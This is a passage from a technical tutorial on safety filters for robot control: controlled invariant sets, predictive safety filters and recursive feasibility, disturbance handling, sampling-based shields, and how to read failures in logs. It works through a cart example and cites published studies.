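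The proof also assumes that the hand moves at exactly the commanded velocity and can stop instantly. The gain is 10 per second, so staying on the edge of the set requires a deceleration of 10 times the approach speed. If commands range from −1 to 1, the model allows speeds up to 0.2 m/s along each axis, which requires a deceleration of 2 m/s². Many arms can brake that hard, but the theorem does not guarantee it, and an arm moving at 1 m/s would need 10 m/s².

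In 1,600 simulated episodes, the filtered policy avoided collisions 77.9 per cent of the time when it controlled only the hand's position, and 68.9 per cent when it also controlled its rotation. Without the filter, the figures were 18.7 and 17.1 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to perception errors and to parts of the arm that the filter does not guard.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended AEGIS to guard the gripper, wrist and forearm and to track a moving object. In simulation, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent. Any unintended movement of the object by more than 1 mm counted as a collision. In a small hardware test, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

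Agarwal presents these results as empirical. The barrier condition would guarantee safety for a stationary object if the geometry were exact, control were continuous and the program always had a solution, but the real system meets none of these conditions reliably. When the program has no solution, the software executes the policy's original action. The same choice sends the coasting cart into the wall at 2.6 m/s.

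Perception errors explain only a small part of the remaining collisions. In one test, the filter's collision rate was 22.44 per cent when it used cameras and 18.43 per cent when it received the object's exact shape and motion. The other causes may include the unguarded elbow and upper arm, the approximate model of how the links move, and the time between control steps. Agarwal also tested OSCBF, a filter that acts on joint torques, configured with the simulated arm's torque limits. Its collision rate was 48.96 per cent, but its model of the robot leaves out the open fingertips, so the comparison does not show whether including torque limits helps.

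Another way to handle a program that has no solution is to add a slack variable, which allows violations of the barrier condition but penalizes them. The program then always returns an action, but the action may be unsafe. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a standard filter of this kind and adapts it to policies that output several actions at once by correcting the whole sequence together.

Filters can also make it harder for the policy to finish its task. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the arm to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, and the policy then sometimes behaved erratically. In Agarwal's tests with stationary objects, 1.50 per cent of episodes without a filter avoided the object but did not complete the task. Guarding more of the arm raised that share to 21.94 per cent.

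Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, address this by training the policy on demonstrations that complete the task along different paths. In tests on a real arm, the extra demonstrations raised the rate of safe task completion from 0 per cent to as much as 90 per cent. They rely on the filter for safety. They state that enforcing the barrier condition keeps the robot in the set, but they do not show that the arm's actuators can always satisfy that condition.

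## Planning ahead so that a plan always exists

A robot can avoid computing a large safe set in advance by planning, at every control step, a short sequence of actions that obeys the limits and ends in a small controlled invariant set, such as the states in which it stands still. If the model is exact, carrying out the first action of such a plan always leads to a state from which another plan exists.

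### How far ahead to look

Model predictive control is the usual way to plan repeatedly. At each step the controller measures the state, uses a model of the robot to find the best sequence of N actions within the limits, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. N is called the horizon.

A planner with a short horizon can lead the robot into a state from which it cannot avoid breaking a limit. On the gridded cart, for example, a two-step planner accepts the losing state at 5 m and 3 m/s, because braking twice breaks no limit. After the first step the cart needs a new two-step plan, but none exists, because even full braking would take it 1 m past the wall.

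The remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, which is a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. If this is the set of states in which the cart has stopped, the two-step planner rejects the state at 5 m and 3 m/s, because the cart would still be moving after two steps. For the same reason, it rejects a speed of 3 m/s even a kilometre from the wall.

The table gives the smallest distance at which a cart moving at 3 m/s has a plan, and the smallest at which some plan lets it keep that speed for the next step.

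| Horizon | No terminal set: has a plan | No terminal set: may keep speed | Must end stopped: has a plan | Must end stopped: may keep speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 5 m | 6 m | never | never |
| 3 steps | 6 m | 8 m | 6 m | never |
| 4 steps | 6 m | 9 m | 6 m | 9 m |

The winning region requires 6 m and 9 m. Without a terminal set, even the three-step planner fails, because it lets the cart keep its speed at 8 m and then has no plan at 5 m. Four steps are enough, but the designer knows this only because the deletion algorithm has already solved the game. With the terminal set, the planner is safe at every horizon, and a longer horizon only gives the cart more freedom. A cart that starts from rest and must always be able to stop within an N-step horizon never goes faster than N − 1 m/s, so a two-step horizon would limit it to 1 m/s.

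### Why the next plan exists

Suppose at some step the controller has a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1}. According to the model, this plan takes the robot through states x₁, …, x_N, which all obey the limits, and x_N lies in the terminal set S. The controller carries out u₀. If the model is exact, the robot is now at x₁.

Drop u₀ from the plan. The remaining N − 1 actions lead from x₁ to x_N through states that the planner has already checked. Because S is controlled invariant, some available action u_S keeps the robot in S for one more step. Append it to get

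u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, u_S.

This sequence has N actions, obeys the limits and ends in S, so the new planning problem has a solution. The same argument applies at every later step, so the planning problem always has a solution, a property called recursive feasibility.

On the grid with a four-step horizon, a cart at 9 m and 3 m/s can keep its speed for one step and then brake for three. This takes it to 6 m, 3 m, 1 m and 0 m, where it stops. After the first step, the three braking steps remain, and the appended action is to stand still.

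The optimiser may well find a better plan than this one, and the proof holds whichever it picks. The proof also does not depend on the objective, so the robot's task can change at every step without affecting safety.

The states that have a plan therefore form an implicit controlled invariant set, like those of Anevlavis, Tabuada and colleagues. N rounds of the predecessor recursion, starting from S, produce this same set, but the planner never has to compute its boundary. It only has to find one plan from the robot's current state.

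### Predictive safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, used this proof to build a safety filter for any learned policy. If the policy proposes u_p, the filter solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_p‖ subject to the dynamics, the limits at every step, and x_N in S.

The filter passes the proposed action through if some valid plan begins with that action. Otherwise, it sends the closest action that does begin a valid plan. On the gridded cart with a four-step horizon, this filter permits exactly the actions in the shield's table, without computing the table.

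The saving is large for robots with many joints. Using a grid is far from feasible for a seven-joint arm, but a filter with a 20-step horizon has to choose only 140 numbers at each control step. The problem to solve during operation is harder, however, because the filter has to find a whole trajectory instead of checking a single step. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that this problem is a quadratic program if the dynamics are linear and the limits and terminal set have flat faces. For nonlinear dynamics the problem is nonconvex, and a solver may fail to find a plan even though one exists.

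### When the solver is late or finds nothing

If the solver doesn't find a new plan in time, the robot can continue with the old one. The remaining actions of the old plan are still valid and end in the terminal set, where a simple controller can take over. In the cart example, the cart would still brake to a stop in time even if the planning software crashed permanently, provided that a separate program carries out the stored actions. Safety therefore depends on the solver only at the start, when the robot needs its first plan.

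If the filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger finds no plan of length N, it looks for one of length N − 1, which must exist because the unused part of the previous plan is one. If the full-length problem still has no solution at the next step, the filter tries N − 2, and so on down to zero, when the robot has reached the terminal set. Replanning with a shorter horizon has an advantage over replaying the stored actions because the new plan starts from the measured state.

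This fallback also allows a looser terminal set. The robot may leave the set again, as long as a known controller keeps it within the limits from then on. Wabersich and Zeilinger used such a set in a simulation where a program learned to swing a pendulum up from its hanging position. The angle had to stay between −60° and 185°, so the pendulum could swing at most 5° past upright. The terminal set contained all states within 30° of hanging with a speed of at most 30° per second, and the terminal controller applied no torque. A pendulum at 30° that is still swinging outwards leaves this set, which is safe if it turns back before −60°.

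The filter planned 20 steps ahead. With it, the program learned the swing-up in eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, and never broke a limit. The same learning policy did break a limit when it ran without the filter.

### Simulating one manoeuvre

The filter does not need to search for a plan if the designer already knows a good emergency manoeuvre. Instead, it simulates this manoeuvre from the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the simulated robot stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set, the filter allows the action. If not, the robot starts the manoeuvre immediately, which is safe because the previous simulation showed that it would work from the current state. The learning literature calls this method model predictive shielding, and Schoellig and colleagues describe it as a predictive safety filter based on simulation.

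For the cart, braking as hard as possible is the best manoeuvre, so the filter is no more cautious than one that searches for a plan. In general, it is more cautious. If a car can swerve around an obstacle but cannot stop in front of it, a safe plan exists, but a filter that simulates only braking will not find it. A designer can add more manoeuvres and have the filter wait to intervene until only one of them still works. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting each other checks nine manoeuvres.

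The F-16's ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, simulates only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. It compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer, and starts the manoeuvre when the path touches the buffer. In the May 2016 recovery, the student's turn had reached nearly 9 g at more than 400 knots. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover, and the system took over at about the time of the third call. The air force had installed the system on these jets less than two years earlier.

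A single fixed manoeuvre has practical advantages for such a system. Engineers can test it thoroughly beforehand, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their training. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity was one reason pilots trusted the system.

The system releases control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, rather than bringing it to a state that it could hold forever, and keeps monitoring in case another recovery becomes necessary. The designers also chose to leave the system inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed, so it offers no protection in those cases.

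Designers can choose how much to simulate and how much to compute in advance. The larger the terminal set computed in advance, the shorter the simulation can be. Simulation adapts more easily to a changing environment because the program only has to update its map or model, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

### Disturbances

The proof assumed that the robot arrives exactly at x₁, so it no longer holds if something pushes the robot off course. Suppose the original cart, with continuous distance and speed, is 4.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s and plans to brake fully for three seconds. After one second it should be 2 m away at 2 m/s. But if a push adds 0.2 m/s² toward the wall during that second, the cart is 1.9 m away at 2.2 m/s. It then needs 2.42 m to stop, so the old plan ends in a crash and no new plan can prevent it.

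Constraint tightening restores the proof. The planner must obey stricter limits than the real ones, and the planner's limits get stricter for later steps of the plan. When a push knocks the robot off course, the old plan still leaves it some room to correct the error.

The cart shows how this works. Assume one-second steps, a push of at most 0.2 m/s² that stays constant during each step, and "stopped" as the terminal set. One push changes the distance by up to 0.1 m and the speed by up to 0.2 m/s. If it was a forward push, the cart can cancel it by braking 0.4 m/s² harder than planned in the next step and 0.2 m/s² less hard in the step after that. Between the two steps, the cart is still 0.1 m too close to the wall. The planner therefore uses these limits:

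| Step of the plan | Largest acceleration or braking | Smallest distance at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 m/s² | 0.1 m |
| Second | 0.6 m/s² | 0.2 m |
| Third and later | 0.4 m/s² | 0.2 m |

After the worst push, the cart can form a new plan by taking the rest of the old one, adding the two corrections, and appending "stand still". The old second action, at most 0.6 m/s², becomes the new first action, and with the correction of 0.4 m/s² it is at most 1 m/s². The old third action, at most 0.4 m/s², becomes the second, and with the correction of 0.2 m/s² it is at most 0.6 m/s². The distance limits also hold. At the end of the next step the cart may be 0.1 m closer to the wall than planned, but the old plan kept a margin of 0.2 m there and the new one needs only 0.1 m. After that step the two plans coincide. The corrected plan therefore obeys the tightened limits, and recursive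 feasibility holds for any horizon of at least three steps.

The guarantee requires extra distance. At 3 m/s this planner needs a six-step horizon and 6.9 m of distance, while 5.6 m is enough for the best possible controller under the same pushes. The fixed correction rule reserves up to 0.6 m/s² of braking, which is more than the pushes strictly require. A gentler rule would reserve less braking but need a larger distance margin.

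Wabersich and Zeilinger tightened the limits for nonlinear robots by a formula. Step i of the plan may use only a fraction 1 − εᵢ of each limit, where

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ).

Here ε is the size of the disturbance, and ρ, which is less than 1, measures how quickly feedback can remove a deviation. In the pendulum test, with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the range of permitted angles shrinks over the 20 steps from [−60°, 185°] to about [−37°, 114°]. With the same values, a 58-step plan would have no permitted angles left. A longer plan is therefore not always better when there are disturbances.

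In their filter, the disturbance is the error of a learned model, and the guarantee holds with a chosen probability. The planner has to stay where the model is accurate enough, so the filter interferes less as the robot gathers data. Under their theorem, the proof works for any amount of tightening if the model error is small enough, but the theorem gives no value for that error. They chose the values for the pendulum by running random simulations, so the test illustrates the theorem but is not proven to meet its conditions.

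A disturbance outside the assumed bound can still leave the robot without a plan. For this case, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, added a second planning problem that penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them. This problem always has a solution, and its solutions steer the robot back towards states where the original problem can be solved. Schoellig and colleagues explain that for convex problems, a large enough linear penalty ensures that the plan breaks a limit only if every plan would. This recovery suits limits that a robot can exceed briefly, such as a speed limit, but it cannot prevent a collision when a cart is already too close to the wall to stop.

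### A terminal set for each kind of robot

The proof works for any controlled invariant terminal set, but which sets have this property depends on the robot.

For an arm, the usual choice is to be at rest in a posture that its motors or brakes can hold against gravity, including the weight of any load. The horizon has to be long enough for all the joints to stop.

A drone's state should include its battery charge. Hovering drains the battery, so the set of hovering states is not controlled invariant, and the terminal set has to consist of states in which the drone is at rest on the ground. Every plan must then include a landing that the remaining charge allows. A planner that lets plans end in a hover guarantees safety only until the battery runs low.

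Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circles that the aircraft can fly repeatedly. At 50 m/s and a bank angle of 45°, such a circle has a radius of about 255 m, so the aircraft must always have a free area more than 500 m across within reach. For a spacecraft near another one, they use elliptical orbits around the other spacecraft. These orbits need no thrust, so they remain safe even when the fuel has run out.

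Hobbs and colleagues also warn that sets like these are often infinitely thin. A single circle allows only one speed and one heading at each point, so any gust takes the aircraft out of it. The designer needs either a controller that brings the aircraft back or a thicker set around the circle that is robustly invariant. The same holds for a drone at rest in the wind. A learned set can also serve as the terminal set, but only if it has been proven invariant.

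For a vehicle among moving people, stopping may not be enough. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², and people walk at up to 1.5 m/s. The robot needs one second and 0.5 m to stop, during which a person can come 1.5 m closer. If every plan has to end at rest before anyone can reach the robot, it must start braking when a person is 2 m ahead. This gives only passive safety, because a person can still walk into the stopped robot. "Stopped" is invariant for the rule "do not touch anyone while moving" but not for the rule "never be touched". The stricter rule would require a terminal set of places that people and other vehicles cannot reach, such as a fenced parking bay, and a horizon long enough to get there.

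A walking robot cannot stop mid-step. It must first place its feet suitably, which may take several steps. In the simplified walking model described earlier, a planner with "at rest" as its terminal set needs a horizon of only three steps, or 1.2 seconds, to cover nearly every state from which the robot can avoid a fall.

Marching on the spot can also serve as a terminal set, like an aircraft's circle. If the capture point starts 0.1 m to one side of the foot, it is 0.35 m away when the step ends. Placing the other foot 0.45 m to that side puts the capture point 0.1 m from the new foot, on the inner side, and the next step returns the robot to where it began. In the model, the robot can repeat this forever, so a plan that ends in this rhythm need not bring the robot to rest.

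Both sets require power and working joints. Most industrial machines have an emergency stop that cuts the power, but a two-legged robot falls over without power. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kg). It quotes the founder of Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer, as saying that the company's 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This may do less harm than toppling, but it only limits the damage after the guarantee has failed.

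No published international standard yet covers industrial robots that actively balance. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to factories. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap and was a committee draft under review in mid-2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), work officially began in May 2025, and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, expects publication around May 2028. Until then, a manufacturer has to justify its own choice of a safe final state.

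### Planners that sample

Many robots plan by random search because gradient-based solvers struggle in cluttered surroundings. The planner simulates hundreds of random action sequences in parallel and uses the results to choose an action. The search may miss a plan that exists, so it might seem to lose the guarantee.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that keeps a safe plan available even though it searches for plans at random. The filter predicts the state after the proposed action and samples random action sequences from that state. If at least one sequence is safe, the filter allows the proposed action and stores the safe sequence. If none is, it carries out the next action of the stored sequence and appends an action that keeps the state in the terminal set. Failing to sample a safe sequence can therefore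 cause a needless intervention but never a collision.

Park and colleagues prove this for the case where the model is exact, every sampled sequence ends in a controlled invariant set, and the filter finds a safe sequence at the first step. In their first test, all the sequences brought the robot to a stop. They note that the horizon must be longer than the time the robot needs to stop under full braking.

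They also limit how often the filter interferes needlessly. When it overrides the policy after drawing

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

sequences, then with confidence 1 − β, the probability that another draw would have been safe is at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this takes 757 sequences. But the bound depends on how the filter draws them. If it never samples a left turn, it may override an action that is safe only because the robot could turn left, and the bound still holds.

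The choice of sampling distribution mattered more in their tests than the number of samples. One method spread its samples over several groups of routes, while the other concentrated them around a single route. With 757 samples each, the first method intervened at 4,672 positions on a grid of robot positions and the second at 5,730. Drawing ten times as many samples reduced these numbers by less than 3 per cent. In one run with the second method, the robot got stuck among the obstacles, where it was safe but never reached its goal.

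In a second test, a learned controller steered vehicles through a junction without traffic lights. There were 100 cases each with three, four and five vehicles. Without the filter, these led to 4, 12 and 15 collisions respectively, and with it there were none. The filter intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases, so some interventions were unnecessary. It controlled all the vehicles together, which is much easier than avoiding drivers who decide for themselves.

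Planners that average their samples offer weaker guarantees. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) weights each sampled action sequence more heavily the lower its cost, then carries out the first action of the weighted average. If half the good sequences pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average runs into it. Didier, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* that the average may break the limits even if every sample obeys them, and that such planners generally lack recursive feasibility.

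The ReSQ-MPPI planner samples possible plans, guided by a safety value function computed beforehand for a simpler model. It passes the average of these samples to a conventional solver, which looks for the closest plan that obeys the limits. The samples help the solver start near a good route. Simulations compared ReSQ-MPPI with conventional model predictive control and other sampling planners.

| Test | Planner | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
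|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered area, 100 runs | Conventional | 71% | 26% |
| | MPPI with a reachability filter | 0% | 91% |
| | ReSQ-MPPI | 0% | 96% |
| Car race with eight state variables, 50 layouts | Conventional | 58% | 42% |
| | MPPI | 38% | 0% |
| | ReSQ-MPPI | 0% | 98% |

ReSQ-MPPI includes a terminal set in its formulation, and the usual proof would apply if the problem were solved exactly at every step. The tested version does not solve it exactly, because it treats the limits as soft, stops the solver after a few iterations, and in the race uses a value function for a car with fewer state variables. Didier and colleagues offer no proof for the complete system, so the evidence for its safety is the collision rate. There were no collisions in 50 races, but the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

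A real-time simulation of the same planner shows why a stored plan matters. The planner ran 40 times a second, leaving 25 ms for each computation. Computations took 20 ms on average, but the slowest took 28 ms. When the solver finds no valid plan, the software falls back on the previous one, as a predictive safety filter does. But if the previous plan obeyed only soft limits, it may contain a violation, and it may not end in a set of states where the car can stay safe.

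## Checking the guarantee and recognising how it fails

A robot always has a safe action if it starts in a controlled invariant set, if every state in the set has a safe action, and if the real robot behaves as the model assumes. An engineer can check the first two conditions by calculation, but has to measure the robot to check the third.

### What to check, and in what order

The first thing to check is the starting state, because recursive feasibility does not establish that the robot has a first plan (Sambharya, Anand and Pappas, 2026, *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers*). If a filter takes control of the cart 4 m from the wall at 3 m/s, the cart will hit the wall even if the filter has no faults. Starting every run at rest in a state known to be in the set avoids this. But a human operator may hand over control of a moving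 robot, or the filter may restart after a software crash. Both count as new starts, so the filter should test whether the state is in the set before an untested policy takes over.

Next, every state in the set must have an action that passes the one-step test. Under continuous control it is enough to check the boundary, but under digital control states just inside it need checking too, because the cart, at 3 m/s and ten decisions a second, travels about 0.3 m between decisions. The test should use the actions that the finished software permits under all its constraints and the actuator limits, because barriers that are valid separately can conflict.

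The last check evaluates how well the model represents the robot. Hobbs and colleagues call this model validation and distinguish it from verification, which determines whether a system meets its requirements. The engineer measures the weakest braking with the heaviest load on the worst floor, the longest time between a sensor reading and the motors' response, and the largest error in the estimated state. Measuring that error requires an independent instrument, such as a motion-capture system. All these values must lie within the bounds used to compute the set. This check comes last because the measurements take the most work and are wasted if the set fails the one-step test.

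### Why 500 clean runs are not a proof

Even a large number of trial runs can miss a fault, so they are not a reliable replacement for the one-step test. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) found such a case when they compared the two approaches in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

In one simulation, a robot had to reach a target in an unfamiliar room without hitting any obstacles. It measured distances with a 23-beam lidar, a laser sensor, and a learned policy chose how far to turn and move at each step. A shield enforced collision rules and a loop rule. For example, the collision rules forbade turning right if certain beams measured too short a distance. The loop rule forbade the robot from repeating a recent action in the same place. To apply it, the shield divided the possible positions and actions into cells and kept a list of the robot's latest moves.

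Together, these rules can forbid every action. In a tight corner, the collision rules permit only a few actions, and the robot may have tried all of them recently. The table shows the number of test episodes, out of 500, in which the shield found no permitted action.

| Moves remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
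| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 remembered moves and 30 action cells, none of the 500 episodes failed. But a realizability check, carried out before the robot ran, found that this shield can run out of actions. If the robot took an action from each of the 30 cells in the same place within 100 moves, which it never did in these episodes, the loop rule would forbid every action there.

Kim and colleagues wrote the rules in an extension of linear temporal logic that can compare real numbers. A solver determines whether the shield can always choose an action that obeys the rules, whatever sensor readings the stated assumptions allow. This is a safety game with infinitely many states, so the solver might never finish. To ensure that it finishes, Kim and colleagues use a finite number of regions and a limited memory, and they require that the current state and action determine the next value of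 every variable that the rules predict. For example, they replace "the position is the previous position plus the previous movement" with "if the position plus the movement falls in region r, the next position is in r". The second statement doesn't refer to the past, so the solver doesn't have to trace back through earlier positions.

If the check fails, the designer has to change the rules. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, by Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), addresses how to explain the failure to the designer. A failed check does not prove that the robot will get stuck, because the solver may have used a combination of readings that no real room produces.

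Kim and colleagues state that their later experiments used a list of 30 moves and 13 action cells, but their table includes no list of 30 moves and no set of 13 cells. It does include a list of 13 moves with 30 cells, so they probably swapped the two numbers. The counting argument supports this, because 30 moves could block all 13 cells, whereas 13 moves can block at most 13 of 30. Counting cells ignores the collision rules, however, so anyone reusing the shield would still need to run the check on their own parameters. With one remembered move and three cells, the loop rule blocks only one cell, but the shield still ran out of actions in 31 episodes.

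The number of clean runs limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. After 500 clean independent runs, the formula used for sampling a learned set, (1 − p)ᴺ = β, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 such runs a day would have about six failures daily. If the true rate is one in a thousand, 500 runs will show no failure 61 per cent of the time.

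After a large number N of runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure per run is about 3/N. Hobbs and colleagues cite the standard in commercial aviation, where a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it occurs about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble later use.

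Trials on the real robot are still necessary, because they include the real brakes, floor and sensors, which a proof can only make assumptions about.

### Searching for a state without a plan

The corresponding fault in a planner occurs when a plan exists from the current state, but the controller's chosen action leads to a state from which no plan exists. An optimisation program can search for such states directly and is more likely than random trials to find rare ones.

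Suppose a planner for the sampled cart looks only one second ahead and has no terminal set. The cart is 5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and the planner lets it coast because it will still be 2 m from the wall a second later. To avoid going past the wall in the next second, the cart would need an acceleration u ≤ −2, but its brakes allow only u ≥ −1. The starting state was viable, since full braking would have stopped the cart in 4.5 m.

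Finding such a case requires showing that no plan exists from the second state, which means ruling out infinitely many action sequences. Farkas' lemma makes this possible for linear inequalities. It states that a set of them has no solution exactly when some of them, multiplied by non-negative numbers and added together, give a contradiction. Here, adding u ≤ −2 and −u ≤ 1 gives 0 ≤ −1. The program can therefore search for the starting state, the action and the multipliers together. If it finds them, the engineer can replay the counterexample in the simulator. The planner is recursively feasible if the program proves that none exist.

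Löfberg's *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) developed a test of this kind for planners with linear dynamics and limits. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation where some unknowns must be whole numbers. The test has to represent how the planner chooses its action, because the chosen action may be safe even when another available action is not. For a predictive safety filter, the test should instead cover every first action the filter would allow, because the learned policy may propose any of them.

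Sambharya and colleagues extended the approach to robots with nonlinear dynamics whose planners use a linear approximation around the current state. Such a planner solves only one quadratic program per step, but the usual proof of recursive feasibility does not cover it because the approximation changes at every step, and the remainder of the old plan may break the limits under the new approximation. Their verification program searches a given set of states for one from which the planner would find no solution. If it proves that there is none, every planning problem from the first onward has a solution, a property they call feasibility invariance.

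Their model has no disturbances, so the certificate holds only if the robot moves exactly as predicted. The program runs before the robot is in use, so it can take as long as it needs, but it must rule out counterexamples in the whole search region. If an engineer stops it early without finding a counterexample, the result is only a test, not a certificate. For planners that solve the nonlinear problem to a local optimum, Sambharya and colleagues certify stability and performance but not feasibility.

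Random sampling also works when no model is available. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control* (2023) describes drawing random states and checking whether the controller still has a solution at the next step, which can also be done on real hardware. The result is a statement about randomly drawn states that holds with high probability, but according to the paper it does not guarantee recursive feasibility.

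### What the logs show when the guarantee fails

When a planner fails, the log often shows only that the solver found no solution. In the worked example in *Recursive feasibility*, a page of online teaching notes, the first planning problem has a solution but the second has none, so the output is "not a number" values. Several faults can produce this result. To tell them apart, the robot should log the estimated state, the proposed action, the action sent, the model's predicted next state, and the time of each. The most useful signal is the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted state and the next estimated state.

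**Violations between samples.** A robot can break a limit even though every logged state is within it. The sampled cart that started 3 m from the wall at 2.5 m/s satisfied every inequality of its computed set, yet it overshot the limit by 12.5 cm between two samples that both put it exactly at the limit. If the limit is a line on the floor, the only sign in the log is the change in velocity from 0.5 to −0.5 m/s. If it is a real wall, a bumper registers contact although no position logged before the impact is past the limit. The engineer can calculate the overshoot from the last logged speed before the cart turns round (0.5²/2 = 0.125 m), or record the position more often than the controller uses it.

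**Delay.** If the brakes respond 0.2 s after the filter reads the state, a cart coasting at 3 m/s travels another 0.6 m before braking and needs 5.1 m in total to stop. If the filter doesn't account for the delay and brakes at 4.5 m, the cart hits the wall at 1.1 m/s. If the previous command was full acceleration, the cart reaches 3.2 m/s before the brakes respond and needs 5.7 m, so a fixed margin based on coasting is too small. The filter should include commands that have been sent but not yet applied in the state, and predict where the robot will be when the new command takes effect. A constant delay appears in the log as movements that follow the commands by a fixed number of steps, and shifting the commands by that number makes the prediction errors disappear. Occasional delays from slow computation appear as gaps between time stamps.

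**Errors in the estimated state.** Suppose the distance reading may be 0.1 m too long and the speed reading 0.1 m/s too low. At a measured speed of 3 m/s, the filter must allow for 3.1 m/s and require a measured distance of 4.9 m. While the cart brakes fully, its spare distance d − v²/2 should stay constant. If the logged value jumps up and down, the estimate is noisy, and if it falls steadily, the brakes may be weak. The value still stays constant if the distance sensor always reads 0.1 m too long, so the engineer has to check the sensor against an independent measurement.

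Sensors can also miss an object completely. If the robot's 23 lidar beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be about 27 cm apart at a distance of 1 m, so a chair leg could fit between them. Kim and colleagues attribute the few collisions that occurred with their full shield to incomplete observation, and suggest adding beams. The log can then show permitted actions right up to the collision. The realizability check cannot prevent this because it proves only that the rules always leave an action, not that obeying them prevents every collision.

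**Disturbances beyond the bound.** If a prediction error exceeds the assumed bound, the guarantee no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A single large error suggests a push, while errors in the same direction at every braking step suggest a wrong model. For example, if a wet floor reduces the cart's braking to 0.8 m/s², the cart slows by 0.08 m/s every tenth of a second instead of the predicted 0.1 m/s. The log shows no error while the cart coasts, so the engineer may not notice the problem until the cart has to stop. A short braking test at low speed before each run would reveal it. Once the state has left the set, the filter can only choose the action with the least predicted harm.

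**Obstacles that appear too late.** If a person steps out from behind a shelf 4 m in front of a cart moving at 3 m/s, the cart cannot stop in time. The prediction errors in the log stay small because the cart moves as expected, but the safety value drops from positive to negative in a single step when the person appears. The designer has to assume that any place the sensors cannot see may contain an obstacle. With 4 m of clear view, this limits the cart to 2.8 m/s. The limit falls to 1.7 m/s if a person could come out towards the cart at 1.5 m/s and the cart has to be at rest before they meet.

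Tightening a constraint during operation can break the guarantee. Suppose an operator lowers the speed limit from 3 to 2 m/s while the cart is moving at 3 m/s. The cart needs a second to slow down, and until then a planner that enforces the new limit has no solution. The failure appears in the log immediately after a change in the settings, with small prediction errors. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) observe that state-of-the-art shields are static, so a new rule can invalidate them. Loosening a limit is harmless because the old set remains controlled invariant and inside the constraint set. Before tightening a limit, the software should check whether the current state lies in the controlled invariant set for the new limit. If it does not, the software can keep the old limit while it steers the robot into the new set.

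New information can also cause this failure, even if the limits don't change. In *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information*, Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden study planners that receive forecasts of disturbances, such as gusts, and identify the loss of recursive feasibility as one of the main difficulties. When the forecast changes, the rest of the old plan may break a limit because it was made for the old forecast.

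### Safe but stuck

A robot that stands still forever in a safe place satisfies every guarantee described so far. Controlled invariance ensures only that the robot never breaks a limit, not that it finishes its task. Kim and colleagues' navigation tests show how large the difference between the two can be. Each figure from these tests is an average over 500 runs.

| Policy | Result | No shield | Collision rules only | Collision and loop rules | Both, with closest safe turn |
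|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | reached target | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| | collided | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Partly trained | reached target | 77% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| | collided | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without lidar data | reached target | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |
| | collided | 78% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The last policy was a trained one that no longer received the lidar readings, although the shield still did. With the collision rules alone, it stopped colliding but reached the target in only 40 per cent of runs, a failure that counting only collisions would have missed. Kim and colleagues report that the shield turned unsafe runs into timeouts, in which the robot moved back and forth until time ran out.

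The loop rule helped this policy escape some of these situations. Choosing the safe turn closest to the one the policy proposed helped more, raising its success rate from 47 to 69 per cent. For the trained policies, the gains were only a few percentage points, about as large as the variation between groups of runs.

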